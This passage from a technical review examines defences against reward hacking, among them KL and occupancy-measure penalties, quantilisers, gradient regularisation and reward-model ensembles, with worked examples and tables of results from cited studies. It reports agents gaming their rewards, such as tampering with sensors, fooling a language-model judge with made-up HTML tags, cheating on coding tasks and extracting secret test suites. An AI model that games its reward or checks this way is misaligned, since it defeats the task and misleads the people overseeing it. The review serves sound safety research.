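But the true reward may not be among the candidates. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps by where they lead, the standard method of learning a reward from their choices learns how promising each state is instead of how rewarding it is, even with unlimited data. Several reward models trained on the same choices would then converge on the same mistake, and an agent that looked for disagreement between them would find none. This allows another hack that changes little and scores well under every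 candidate.

The same three researchers reach a broader conclusion in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, about very capable agents that judge plans only by their outcomes. They ask how much information about the true reward a fixed proxy must contain to keep such an agent above a safety threshold. Their lower bound is

information needed ≥ D / p

Here p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. D measures how far the safety threshold lies above the result of optimising a random reward. If the threshold is 0.5 on a scale up to 1, and a random reward would lead to about 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy then needs at least 2.3 million bits. In their example of an agent that maintains an energy grid's software, they think the proxy would really need far more bits than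 anyone could supply.

A fixed mixture of the two defences does not obviously escape the theorem. If the agent scores each outcome by its lowest candidate reward, the result is another fixed reward function, so the theorem applies to it. This remains true if the agent also subtracts a penalty for the outcome's distance from some fixed state. A penalty with an inaction baseline might escape the theorem, because it depends on the agent's environment and the theorem assumes that the proxy doesn't. The bound also assumes that knowing the reward of one outcome gives no information about the rewards of others. A second version lets groups of similar outcomes share a reward, but the researchers argue that the requirement usually stays huge.

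They identify two remedies, which closely match the pair in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. One is to limit what the agent can do. They prove that, under mild conditions, some proxy and some degree of restraint will beat the best uninformed behaviour, however little information the proxy contains. The other is to keep updating the objective while the agent works, which they recommend but don't analyse. So the newer theory strengthens the case against leaving a capable agent alone with a fixed objective, but adds no proof that the two remedies work better together.

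*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) finds that some reward errors can help policy gradient, a standard training method that makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. Under an accurate reward, a model can settle on a mediocre output and take arbitrarily long to find the best one. A proxy reward that wrongly gives the mediocre output a low score avoids this delay. A defence that discounts the reward wherever it may be wrong could therefore also discount errors that help.

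*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* comes closest to a theory of both defences in one agent. It gives the agent five separate objectives in strict order of priority: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, limiting impact and doing the task. The impact term is a version of AUP for agents that can't observe the whole state of the world. In a one-round game, the probability of a safety failure is at most a constant times the size of the errors in learning and planning. A small error therefore creates at most a small risk, whereas in the three-state example a small error caused the worst outcome.

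The difference lies in the assumptions. The weights of the five objectives are far enough apart that a small error can't reverse their order, and the error has to be small in every situation, including those not seen in training. The agent defers because its first objective rewards waiting, so it would defer even if it were certain what people want. Because the impact term takes priority over the task, the cleaning robot would leave the floor dirty if the auxiliary rewards depended at all on whether it was clean.

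### Experiments that come close

No experiment appears to have compared agents with neither defence, reward uncertainty alone, an impact penalty alone, and both. Researchers have mostly treated the defences as alternatives. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022), for example, lists redesigning the reward, restricting the agent's actions and penalising departures from a baseline as separate approaches.

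*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) is the closest test. A robot has to turn off a switch on the far side of a building. It could walk over a clean carpet, move boxes that may contain something fragile, or open a door, but it doesn't know which of these the owner would mind. It won't change anything it is unsure about, which amounts to an infinite penalty for those changes. It can then ask the owner one question about a limited number of items.

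The robot first works out which items could matter. If it would leave a box alone whatever the owner said about the other items, it needn't ask about that box. It then picks the question with the smallest worst-case regret. Suppose the robot loses 8 points of reward on the safe route, 3 on a route over the carpet and 5 on a route through the door, and it can ask about either the carpet or the door, but not both. If it asks about the door and only the carpet turns out to be allowed, it loses 8 points when it could have lost 3, a regret of 5. If it asks about the carpet and only the door is allowed, the regret is 3, so it asks about the carpet.

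Zhang and colleagues ran 1,500 trials on a six-by-six grid with ten carpets in random places. The robot lost no reward for walking on a carpet, and lost a random amount of up to 1 for walking on any other square. It could always avoid the carpets by following the edge. The robot that chose its question this way had lower worst-case regret than robots that asked at random or didn't ask. Its advantage over other ways of choosing was largest when ten carpets mattered and it could ask about four. When it could ask about nearly all of them, the choice of question made little difference.

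The robot that asked no questions still had the strict impact limit, so this part of the experiment shows what asking questions adds to the limit. The study can't show what the limit itself adds, because no robot asked questions without it. All the robots avoided forbidden side effects by design and differed only in how efficiently they reached the switch. The reward for reaching it was correct, so there was no error in the reward to exploit. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), by the same researchers, considers a robot that starts with no route it knows to be safe and must find one with as few questions as possible or prove that none exists.

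*Be Considerate* puts uncertainty inside the impact term. The agent has a probability distribution over how much other people value each final state, and the paper compares several ways of using it. Suppose two equally likely value functions both rate the starting state at 10, and a plan would change the ratings to 14 and 4. Averaging them gives 9, and taking the worst case gives 4. A third formula gives no credit for improvements, so it counts the 14 as 10 and averages that with the 4 to get 7. But the agent is unsure only about what others want, and takes its own reward as given. A cleaning robot built this way might avoid harming the plants and the flats below, but it would still have an incentive to alter the sensor if nobody else depended on it.

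*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* tests a form of reward uncertainty without an impact penalty. It argues that an agent can obey every constraint on its behaviour and still exploit its reward. It therefore suggests adding constraints as a second layer of protection, but doesn't test the combination. Its method assumes that errors in the reward are large only where the agent's estimates, or the people who rated its behaviour, disagree. That assumption fails if the agent hides dust under a rug, because everyone who looks at the floor will agree that it is clean.

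## Can staying close to known behaviour stand in for doubt about the reward?

Reward uncertainty requires the designer to supply candidate rewards, and an impact penalty requires them to choose a measure of impact. Both defences can fail to stop an agent from sweeping dust under a rug. In a third approach, the designer picks a *reference policy*, a way of behaving that people already find acceptable, and penalises the agent for departing from it. This requires neither candidate rewards nor a measure of impact.

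This is the usual safeguard when developers train a language model on human judgements. The reference policy is the model as it was before reinforcement learning, and the agent maximises

proxy reward − λ × KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference policy is the average, over the actions the agent now takes, of ln(new probability / reference probability). It is zero if the agent behaves exactly like the reference policy, and infinite if it ever does something that the reference policy never does.

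### Changes in behaviour and changes in the world

Amodei and colleagues also suggested using a known safe policy, as a baseline for measuring impact. Their penalty would compare the futures that the safe policy and the new policy lead to, whereas the KL penalty compares the policies' choices. Altering the cleaning robot's sensor barely disturbs the room, so an impact penalty hardly discourages it. But if the owner's previous robot only ever cleaned or stood idle, the KL penalty for altering the sensor is infinite. The same is true of tipping out the pots, flooding the room and sweeping dust under the rug, so the penalty rules out all four even if nobody has thought of them.

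The KL penalty can also miss harm that an impact penalty would catch, because a small change in behaviour can have large effects. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give the example of a program that controls a diabetic patient's insulin and has a proxy reward for keeping costs down. After training, it tends to give only slightly less insulin than the reference policy does, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

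Small differences can add up like this whenever their effects last. Suppose an agent starts in a good state and has a 1% chance on each step of falling permanently into a bad one. With a discount factor of 0.99, it spends about half of its discounted time in the bad state. If training raises the chance to 2%, the share rises to about two thirds, yet the KL divergence at each step is only 0.004. Doubling a 0.1% chance with a discount factor of 0.999 has the same effect, and the divergence is a tenth as large. Laidlaw and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities, however the designer scales it, can guarantee that the agent does at least as well as the reference policy.

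Laidlaw and colleagues propose penalising differences in the *occupancy measure* instead, which is how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits discounted. In the insulin example, the state includes the patient's glucose level, so unhealthy levels count as a departure. For a chatbot that gives one reply to one prompt, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent, because the reply doesn't affect which prompt comes next. They expect the penalties to differ for language models that hold long conversations or use tools.

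### A penalty as an imagined opponent

*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) proves that penalising an agent for departing from a reference policy is closely related to doubting the reward. The theorem covers any convex penalty on the occupancy measure, which roughly means that the penalty for a mixture of two policies is never larger than the average of their separate penalties. The best policy under such a penalty is also the best policy for a different reward, which an imagined opponent has chosen to make the agent's prospects as poor as possible. The opponent is also penalised for moving the reward away from the proxy, by an amount that depends on the form of the agent's penalty.

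The theorem also covers an ordinary impact penalty, but only trivially. If the penalty depends only on the state and the action, the opponent's only option is to subtract it from the proxy. An agent with this penalty therefore acts as if it were certain of a different reward, whereas a KL penalty makes an agent act as if it were unsure which of many rewards is the true one.

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, worked out what the opponent can do under a KL penalty. Let Δ(a) be the amount the opponent takes off the reward for action a. In each state, its choices must satisfy

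sum over actions of (reference probability of a) × exp(Δ(a)/λ) ≤ 1

The opponent can therefore take a lot off an action that the reference policy rarely chooses, but only if it raises the reward for others. Its most damaging choice is

Δ(a) = λ × ln(new probability of a / reference probability of a)

Suppose the owner's previous robot cleaned on 89% of days, stood idle on 10% and altered its sensor on 1%. The table shows the best policy for a new robot with λ = 20, and the opponent's response.

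| Action | Previous robot | New robot | Proxy score | Opponent's change | Score after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 89% | 86.9% | 10 | +0.5 | 10.5 |
| Do nothing | 10% | 5.9% | 0 | +10.5 | 10.5 |
| Alter the sensor | 1% | 7.2% | 50 | −39.5 | 10.5 |

After the opponent's changes, every action is worth the same, so the robot can't raise its score by changing its policy. Brekelmans and colleagues prove that the robot's average score is at least 10.5 under every reward the opponent could have chosen.

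The owner's second reading gives 10 for cleaning and 0 for the other two actions. It lies outside the opponent's limits because it lowers one score and raises none. Adding 2.1 points to all three scores brings it inside the limits without changing what the owner prefers, so the guarantee under the original scores is 10.5 − 2.1 = 8.4 points. The new robot earns 8.7, so the guarantee holds, but the old robot earned 8.9, so the owner would have done better to keep it. With λ = 40, the new robot alters the sensor on only 2.7% of days and earns slightly more than the old one.

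A KL penalty can therefore stand in for only one kind of reward uncertainty. It makes the agent treat the proxy as least reliable for actions that the reference policy rarely takes, whatever the designer may have meant. The agent also doesn't learn about the true reward, so it has no reason to ask the owner a question or to wait while the owner decides whether to switch it off.

### Reward hacking as a broken correlation

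To choose a penalty that produces a better policy than the reference policy, we need some assumption about how the proxy relates to the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the two rewards have a positive correlation, r, over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. They call a proxy that meets this condition reasonable, and define reward hacking as what occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy does.

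Under this definition, maximising a reward unrelated to the designer's aim doesn't count as reward hacking, because that reward was never a proxy for the aim. A mediocre result doesn't count either, as long as it is no worse than the reference policy's. Under an earlier definition, a proxy turned out to be "unhackable" only if it was a multiple of the true reward, which designers can rarely provide.

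Laidlaw (2025), in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, says the reference policy can represent the behaviour the designer had in mind when writing the proxy. Similarly, Alice had only lawns and dirt paths in mind when she wrote the reward that left out lava.

In the cleaning example, the correlation depends heavily on how often the previous robot altered the sensor. If it never did, the proxy and the second reading agree on all its behaviour, and r = 1. If it altered the sensor on 1% of days, r falls to 0.34.

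Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, for any policy that does only things the reference policy sometimes does,

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Each gain is the improvement over the reference policy, measured in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under that policy. The χ² (chi-squared) term also measures how far the two occupancy measures differ. It is the average, over the states and actions the agent now visits, of (new frequency / reference frequency) − 1. A designer who can't observe the true reward can still maximise the right-hand side, and if it rises above zero, the true reward must have improved.

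The χ² divergence grows much faster than the KL divergence when the agent does things the reference policy rarely did. The table compares them for an agent that now takes a given action half the time.

| How often the reference policy took the action | KL divergence | χ² divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.51 | 1.8 |
| 1% | 1.61 | 24 |
| 0.1% | 2.76 | 249 |

Nobody can calculate occupancy measures exactly in a large environment, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network, a discriminator, to tell whether a state and action came from the agent or from the reference policy. They use its output to estimate the ratio between how often the agent and the reference policy produce that state and action, and they base the penalty on this ratio. They alternate between training the discriminator and training the agent.

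They tested the method in five environments. In the traffic simulation, self-driving cars share a road with human drivers, and the proxy rewards average speed instead of short journeys. Without a penalty, the self-driving cars block the slip roads, so motorway traffic moves freely while the cars behind them wait indefinitely. The pandemic proxy ignores the political damage lockdowns cause, and the glucose proxy rewards saving money on insulin. A gardening robot gets extra proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where it sees all the tomatoes as watered. For the chatbot, a small reward model is the proxy and a larger one serves as the true reward. The table gives the true reward for each method at its best penalty weight.

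| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tried |

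Without a penalty, every agent did worse than its reference policy. The occupancy penalty made the greatest difference for glucose, where the KL penalty on actions did not help. For the pandemic, the occupancy penalty closed only about a tenth of the gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward. The form of the penalty also matters, because a χ² penalty on states alone scored −2.18 in the traffic simulation, barely better than the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train the chatbot on the larger reward model because they found that it would also be hacked with enough optimisation.

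They also chose each penalty weight by looking at the true reward, which a designer can't do. Under the theorem, the weight should be proportional to √(1 − r²), but this can be misleading. If the previous cleaning robot never altered its sensor, r is 1 and the weight is zero. The only thing stopping the new robot from altering the sensor is then the theorem's condition that it must never do anything the old one didn't.

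### Planning against every correlated reward

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) include an explicit opponent that picks the worst reward for the agent among those that have correlation r with the proxy. The agent maximises its score against this opponent. This is worst-case planning over an infinite set of candidate rewards.

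We can derive the worst case in a few steps. First, rescale the proxy so that it has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, and do the same to the true reward. The true reward then splits into two parts:

true reward = r × proxy + √(1 − r²) × remainder

The remainder also has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, and is uncorrelated with the proxy. The opponent can choose any remainder that meets these conditions.

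Now take a policy with an average proxy score of p, and divide how often it visits each state and takes each action there by how often the reference policy does. Under the reference policy, the variance of this ratio is χ². Some of that variance arises because the agent now goes more often where the proxy is high, and this part equals p². The proxy doesn't explain the rest, χ² − p². The opponent does the most damage by making the remainder low wherever the unexplained part of the ratio is high, which gives

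guaranteed gain = r × p − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − p²)

With r = 0.6, √(1 − r²) is 0.8. A policy with a proxy score of 0.9 and a χ² of 1.06 has a guaranteed gain of 0.54 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.14 standard deviations. A more aggressive policy, with a proxy score of 3 and a χ² of 25, has a guaranteed gain of 1.8 − 0.8 × 4 = −1.4. It might still improve the true reward but could also do 1.4 standard deviations worse than the reference policy. Laidlaw's formula gives 0.13 and −1.67 for the same two policies, so the new formula gives slightly higher guarantees.

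The formula doesn't penalise changes that simply follow the proxy. If the previous cleaning robot altered its sensor on 1% of days, the best policy under the formula is never to stand idle, to clean on about 95% of days and to alter the sensor on about 5%. The owner's average score under the second reading rises from 8.9 to 9.5. By Laidlaw's definition this isn't reward hacking, although the new robot tampers with its sensor about five times as often as the old one.

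Liu and colleagues compared their max-min method with Laidlaw's occupancy penalty in the same five environments. The guaranteed gains in the table use the value of r, between 0.3 and 0.9, that they selected for each environment.

| Environment | True reward: reference policy | True reward: occupancy penalty | True reward: max-min | Guaranteed gain: occupancy penalty | Guaranteed gain: max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
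| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Chatbot | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

The max-min agent has the better guarantee in all five environments, but the older method earned more true reward in three of them. In the pandemic environment, the older method did worse than the reference policy, so it hacked its reward in this replication.

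All the guarantees are also negative. The reference policy has a guaranteed gain of exactly 0, so keeping it would have been better in every environment by the measure the max-min agent tries to maximise. In the experiments, these agents usually improve on the reference policy, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

Liu and colleagues obtained positive guarantees only in a second version, which adds the assumption that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, as in inverse reward design. The guaranteed gain is 0.20 for traffic and 0.65 for the pandemic if those features are the ones in the proxy, but it falls to −0.12 and −0.17 if the true reward uses other features.

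The max-min agent's performance depends heavily on the choice of r. In the tomato garden, it scored 8.24 with r = 0.4 but 0.16 with r = 0.7, far below the reference policy's 5.96. Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose r when it is unknown. Among other options, they suggest having people score a sample of the reference policy's behaviour, estimating r from the scores, and using the lower end of the confidence interval.

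### Where the reference policy never goes

A correlation under the reference policy does not constrain the reward in states that the policy never visits, so the opponent can assign any reward to them. The guarantee covers only agents that avoid these states. Liu and colleagues excluded them from their worst-case figures and reported separately how often each agent reached them.

In the tomato garden, the max-min agent spent about 0.001% of its discounted time in unvisited territory, compared with 0.025% for the older method. Even 0.001% can matter, because a rescaled reward of −1 million there would lower the agent's average reward by 10. In the traffic simulation, the max-min agent had no recorded visits to such territory. Training the discriminator for longer roughly halved the older method's visits in that simulation, so some of those visits resulted from poor estimates rather than from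 the method's formula. The researchers detected no such visits in the pandemic and glucose environments, but they suspect that the discriminator may fail to recognise rare events.

### Quantilisers

Laidlaw and colleagues mention *quantilisers*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, as another way to avoid reward hacking. A quantiliser ranks the reference policy's actions by proxy reward, keeps the best fraction q of them, and samples from these in proportion to their probability under the reference policy. The previous cleaning robot altered its sensor on 1% of days, so a quantiliser with q = 0.1 alters it on 10% of days and cleans on the rest. An ordinary maximiser would alter it every day.

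A quantiliser makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference policy. Average hidden harm therefore rises by at most a factor of 1/q, provided that harm is never negative. If the reference policy causes an average of €1 of unnoticed damage a day, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 causes an average of at most €10. The designer doesn't need to know what the damage is, or to assume any correlation between the proxy and the true reward.

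Given a correlation, we can also apply the max-min formula, since a quantiliser has a χ² of 1/q − 1. In the table, we assume a single decision and normally distributed proxy scores.

| Fraction kept | Limit on average cost | Proxy score | Guaranteed gain, r = 0.6 | Guaranteed gain, r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A half | 2 times | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| A fifth | 5 times | 1.40 | −0.30 | 0.64 |
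| A tenth | 10 times | 1.75 | −0.89 | 0.52 |
| A hundredth | 100 times | 2.67 | −6.07 | −1.78 |

Even with a strong correlation, the guarantee is best when the agent is only moderately selective. The limit on harm also weakens quickly over a sequence of decisions. An agent that picks from the best tenth of actions at each of ten steps can make a harmful sequence up to ten billion times as likely as it is under ordinary behaviour. If ordinary behaviour carries a small risk of disaster, the limit allows the agent to multiply that risk.

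### The KL penalty in language model training

A language model gives every possible text a nonzero probability, so a KL penalty never rules out a hack. Whether the penalty outweighs the reward from hacking depends on how often the reward model makes very large errors.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) distinguish light-tailed errors in the proxy reward, where huge errors are extremely rare, from heavy-tailed ones, where they are less rare. If the errors are light-tailed, loosening the KL penalty lets the best policy earn an arbitrarily high true reward. If they are heavy-tailed, some policies earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward while being no more useful than the original model.

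Suppose the probability that the reward model overrates a reply by more than x points is 1/x³, so errors of over a million points have a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. If training makes the model produce replies with such errors once in a thousand replies, its average proxy reward rises by at least 1,000, but its KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.03. The other 999 replies are the same as before, so the model is no more useful. If the errors followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the same change would have a KL divergence of about 500 million.

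The χ² penalty can outweigh the gain in reward in this heavy-tailed example, because the square root of χ² is about a million, far more than the gain. In general, the average error can't rise by more than its standard deviation times the square root of χ², so a penalty with a large enough weight can offset any error with a finite standard deviation.

Kwa and colleagues searched for extreme scores in existing reward models, and the results were consistent with light-tailed errors. Their failure case is therefore a concern for future rewards, which could well have heavy tails because many real-world quantities do. The collapse of Laidlaw's chatbot from 16.37 to 9.16 suggests that light tails offer no protection without a penalty.

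The penalty also depends on a reference policy that rarely or never cheats. The Countdown-Code model that ended up cheating on 96% of problems had seen cheating in about 1.2% of its worked examples. If it already cheated at that rate before reinforcement learning, the KL divergence from the rise to 96% would be only about 4, compared with about 20 if it had started out cheating once in a billion attempts.

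Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) report in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that recent work in which a program checks the answers has generally dropped the penalty so that models can move further from their starting point. They cite GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples, though the developers of Kimi kept the penalty to stabilise training. Coding models also learn from automatic checks, and some of the clearest recent hacks, such as extracting a secret test suite, occurred in coding tasks.

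### Avoiding sharp peaks in the reward

Ackermann and colleagues propose a replacement that doesn't tie the model to a reference policy. They assume that similar replies have similar true rewards, so if the proxy gives very different scores to two nearly identical replies, at least one score must be wrong. A narrow peak in the proxy is therefore probably an error, while a broad plateau is more trustworthy.

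Their method, *gradient regularisation*, steers training away from narrow peaks. The gradient measures how steeply the average reward changes as the model's parameters change, and the method subtracts a penalty proportional to its squared length. To estimate the effect of this penalty, the program computes the gradient, moves the parameters slightly in the gradient's direction and computes it again. This raised the time for one update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the replies.

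The table shows results for Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. The figure for instructions is how often a judge preferred the model's reply to a reference reply. The figure for school mathematics is the percentage of correct answers.

| Task and source of reward | Model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, reward model | 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
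| Instructions, reward model | 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Mathematics, fixed rules | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Mathematics, fixed rules | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Mathematics, language model as judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Mathematics, language model as judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The clearest hacking occurred when a language model judged the answers. Models trained without a penalty added many brackets and made-up HTML tags that fooled the judge, and the larger model eventually gave almost no correct answers. The gradient grew just as the hacking began, so developers could perhaps monitor it to detect hacking. When fixed rules judged the answers instead, the KL penalty lowered accuracy or left it about the same, which may explain why developers dropped it.

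Ackermann and colleagues also tested *reference resets*, an existing technique that keeps the KL penalty but regularly replaces the reference policy with the current model. On a summarisation task, resets raised the win rate of a model with 1 billion parameters from 62.2% to 78.1%. In theory, several resets lead to the same best policy as one weaker KL penalty. But weakening the penalty didn't match the result, so the researchers attribute the gain to the flatter regions that training reaches between resets. However, resets discard the original reference policy, so a model that drifts a little before each one can end up far from any behaviour that people have approved.

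The theory behind gradient regularisation assumes actions that vary continuously, but a language model chooses between separate words. The theory's assumption about similar replies is also doubtful in mathematics, where changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong. In the test on instructions, the same model, GPT-4.1 nano, both supplied the training preferences and judged the results, so the test can't reveal errors in that model's preferences.

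Ackermann and colleagues warn that the method might favour a broad plateau where the proxy is wrong, although they saw no case of this. Tampering with tests could produce such a plateau, because once a model has rewritten a test so that every answer passes, small changes to the answer don't change the reward.

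## Does reward uncertainty reduce reward hacking in current training?

Researchers have tried to estimate how reliable each of a reward model's scores is and to lower the doubtful ones. In most experiments this reduces reward hacking without eliminating it. It works worst when every estimate of the reward makes the same mistake. A KL penalty or gradient regularisation can also limit the harm from a bad reward model, without estimating which scores are wrong.

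### Where the uncertainty comes from

A reward model learns from pairs of replies to the same prompt, in which people have marked the reply they prefer. If it gives the two replies scores of r₁ and r₂, it predicts that people will prefer the first with probability

1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁))

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The reward model then gives each reply a single number, so a score of 8 looks the same whether the training data contained thousands of similar replies or none.

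The usual remedy is an *ensemble*, a set of reward models trained on the same data from different random starting points. If the models score a reply differently, its score is doubtful. In *Towards Reliable Alignment*, Banerjee and Gopalan (2024) trained ten reward models in the same way on about 50,000 pairs, and the ten gave widely different scores to one short answer about who created Superman.

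Part of that spread may be meaningless, because the formula uses only the difference between two scores. A model could add 5 to its score for every reply to a prompt without changing any prediction. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out that the lowest score in an ensemble is meaningless if each model has its own zero. They added a term to the training objective that keeps the sum of the two scores in each pair close to zero. The worst-case planners in Lavaland needed a reference point for the same reason.

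A full ensemble multiplies the compute needed for training and scoring, but its members can share most of their network. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), one reward model with three output layers worked about as well as three separate models.

A cheaper method takes the uncertainty from a single model's last layer. This layer typically computes the score as a weighted sum of features, like the linear rewards in inverse reward design. A Bayesian version keeps a probability distribution over the weights. If the weights are independent, the variance of a reply's score is

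(feature 1)² × (variance of weight 1) + (feature 2)² × (variance of weight 2) + …

If a feature hardly varied in the training pairs, its weight stays uncertain, as the lava weight did for Alice's robot. A reply with a lot of that feature therefore gets an uncertain score. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, note that computing this uncertainty takes only one pass through the network. However, the method can't measure uncertainty about anything the network's features leave out.

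### From a spread to a lower score

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways to combine the scores from an ensemble of reward models: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus λ times the variance. Suppose three models score three replies to a question, and λ is 0.5.

| Reply | Scores | True reward | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
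|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 6, 7, 8 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6.7 |
| Off the topic | 2, 3, 19 | 2 | 8 | 2 | −22.3 |
| Wrong, but a long and tidy list | 9, 10, 11 | 3 | 10 | 9 | 9.7 |

The third model badly overrates the off-topic reply, and averaging doesn't correct this, since the off-topic reply still averages 8 and the correct reply 7. Both cautious rules rank the correct reply above the off-topic one. But all three models overrate the list by a similar amount, so it ranks first under every rule.

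Hahami and colleagues show that the three rules are closely related to a single formula:

adjusted score = −β × ln(average of exp(−score/β))

With a very large β this gives the average, and with β close to zero it gives the lowest score. If the possible scores follow a normal distribution, it gives the average minus the variance divided by 2β. The formula comes from imagining an opponent, like the one behind the KL penalty, that makes low scores more probable but is penalised more the further it moves from the original distribution.

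A λ of 0.5 corresponds to a β of 1, for which the formula gives the off-topic reply a score of 2.8. The variance rule gives it −22.3, far below any of the three models' scores, because those scores (2, 3 and 19) are far from normally distributed. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule for small ensembles, which give too few scores to estimate anything more detailed.

Banerjee and Gopalan change the KL limit rather than the scores. They multiply each reply's contribution to the divergence by the variance of its score, so the language model has less freedom to move towards replies with uncertain scores. In a simulation with very unequal variances, this cut the standard deviation of the true reward from 0.13 to 0.04 and left its average at about 4.64. But they assume that the errors in every reply's score average out to zero, which excludes cases like the long list in the table,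 which every model overrates.

### The ensemble studies of 2023

Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of people to measure the true reward. They labelled pairs of replies with this model, then trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models on the labels. In some experiments they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

Coste and colleagues first tried *best-of-n* sampling, in which a language model writes n replies and keeps the one with the highest score. With n as high as 12,500, ensembles raised the final true reward by up to about 30% over single reward models, and by up to about 75% with noisy labels. With noisy labels, averaging the ensemble's scores still allowed reward hacking, and the true reward eventually fell while the proxy reward kept rising. They saw no such fall with either cautious rule.

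Reward hacking was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The cautious rules reduced it, but stopping it also required a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01, which did not noticeably reduce performance. With a single reward model, stopping the hacking required a KL penalty with a weight of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably.

The five reward models in each ensemble started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the starting values of their output layers and the order of their training data. Eisenstein and colleagues, at Google, tested whether more varied ensembles would do better. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. For every task, they then trained five reward models from each language model, for a total of 25 per size.

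The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. The largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy on a summarisation task, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 replies, they disagreed more than half the time on two of the three tasks. Similar accuracy on familiar replies is therefore weak evidence of how reward models will behave under optimisation.

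The researchers also used reward models to pick the best of several summaries, then used a larger reward model to compare each choice with the original model's summary. The chosen summary won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five that shared their pretraining, and 90% with five pretrained separately. The rule for combining the scores made little difference. Averaging usually did about as well as any other rule, and taking the lowest score did worse overall.

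During reinforcement learning, the scores given by the larger model sometimes fell as the training reward rose. This happened most with single reward models and least with ensembles whose members were pretrained separately. PaLM 2, a second judge that was not trained on the preference data, detected more hacking. Evidently, judges trained on the same data as the reward model can miss some of its errors.

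Eisenstein and colleagues then found hacks that persisted even with the most varied ensembles. An assistant trained to be helpful wrote about half its replies as lists, compared with about 8% of the replies in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, leaving fewer chances for error.

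The researchers suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad replies. Reinforcement learning can move a language model far from that boundary, to replies unlike any in the training data, where the reward models all extrapolate the same way.

### Why disagreement misses a shared error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, made this argument precise. Suppose each of J judges makes an error with two independent parts, one common to all the judges and one of its own. Then

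variance of the average judge's error = common variance + (own variance / J)

expected disagreement = own variance × (J − 1)/J

The common part doesn't appear in the second line. For example, if a panel of five judges has a common variance of 4 and each judge's own variance is 0.5, the error variance is 4.1 and the disagreement is only 0.4. A second panel with the two variances swapped has an error variance of 1.3 and a disagreement of 3.2, so it is more accurate even though its judges disagree eight times as much.

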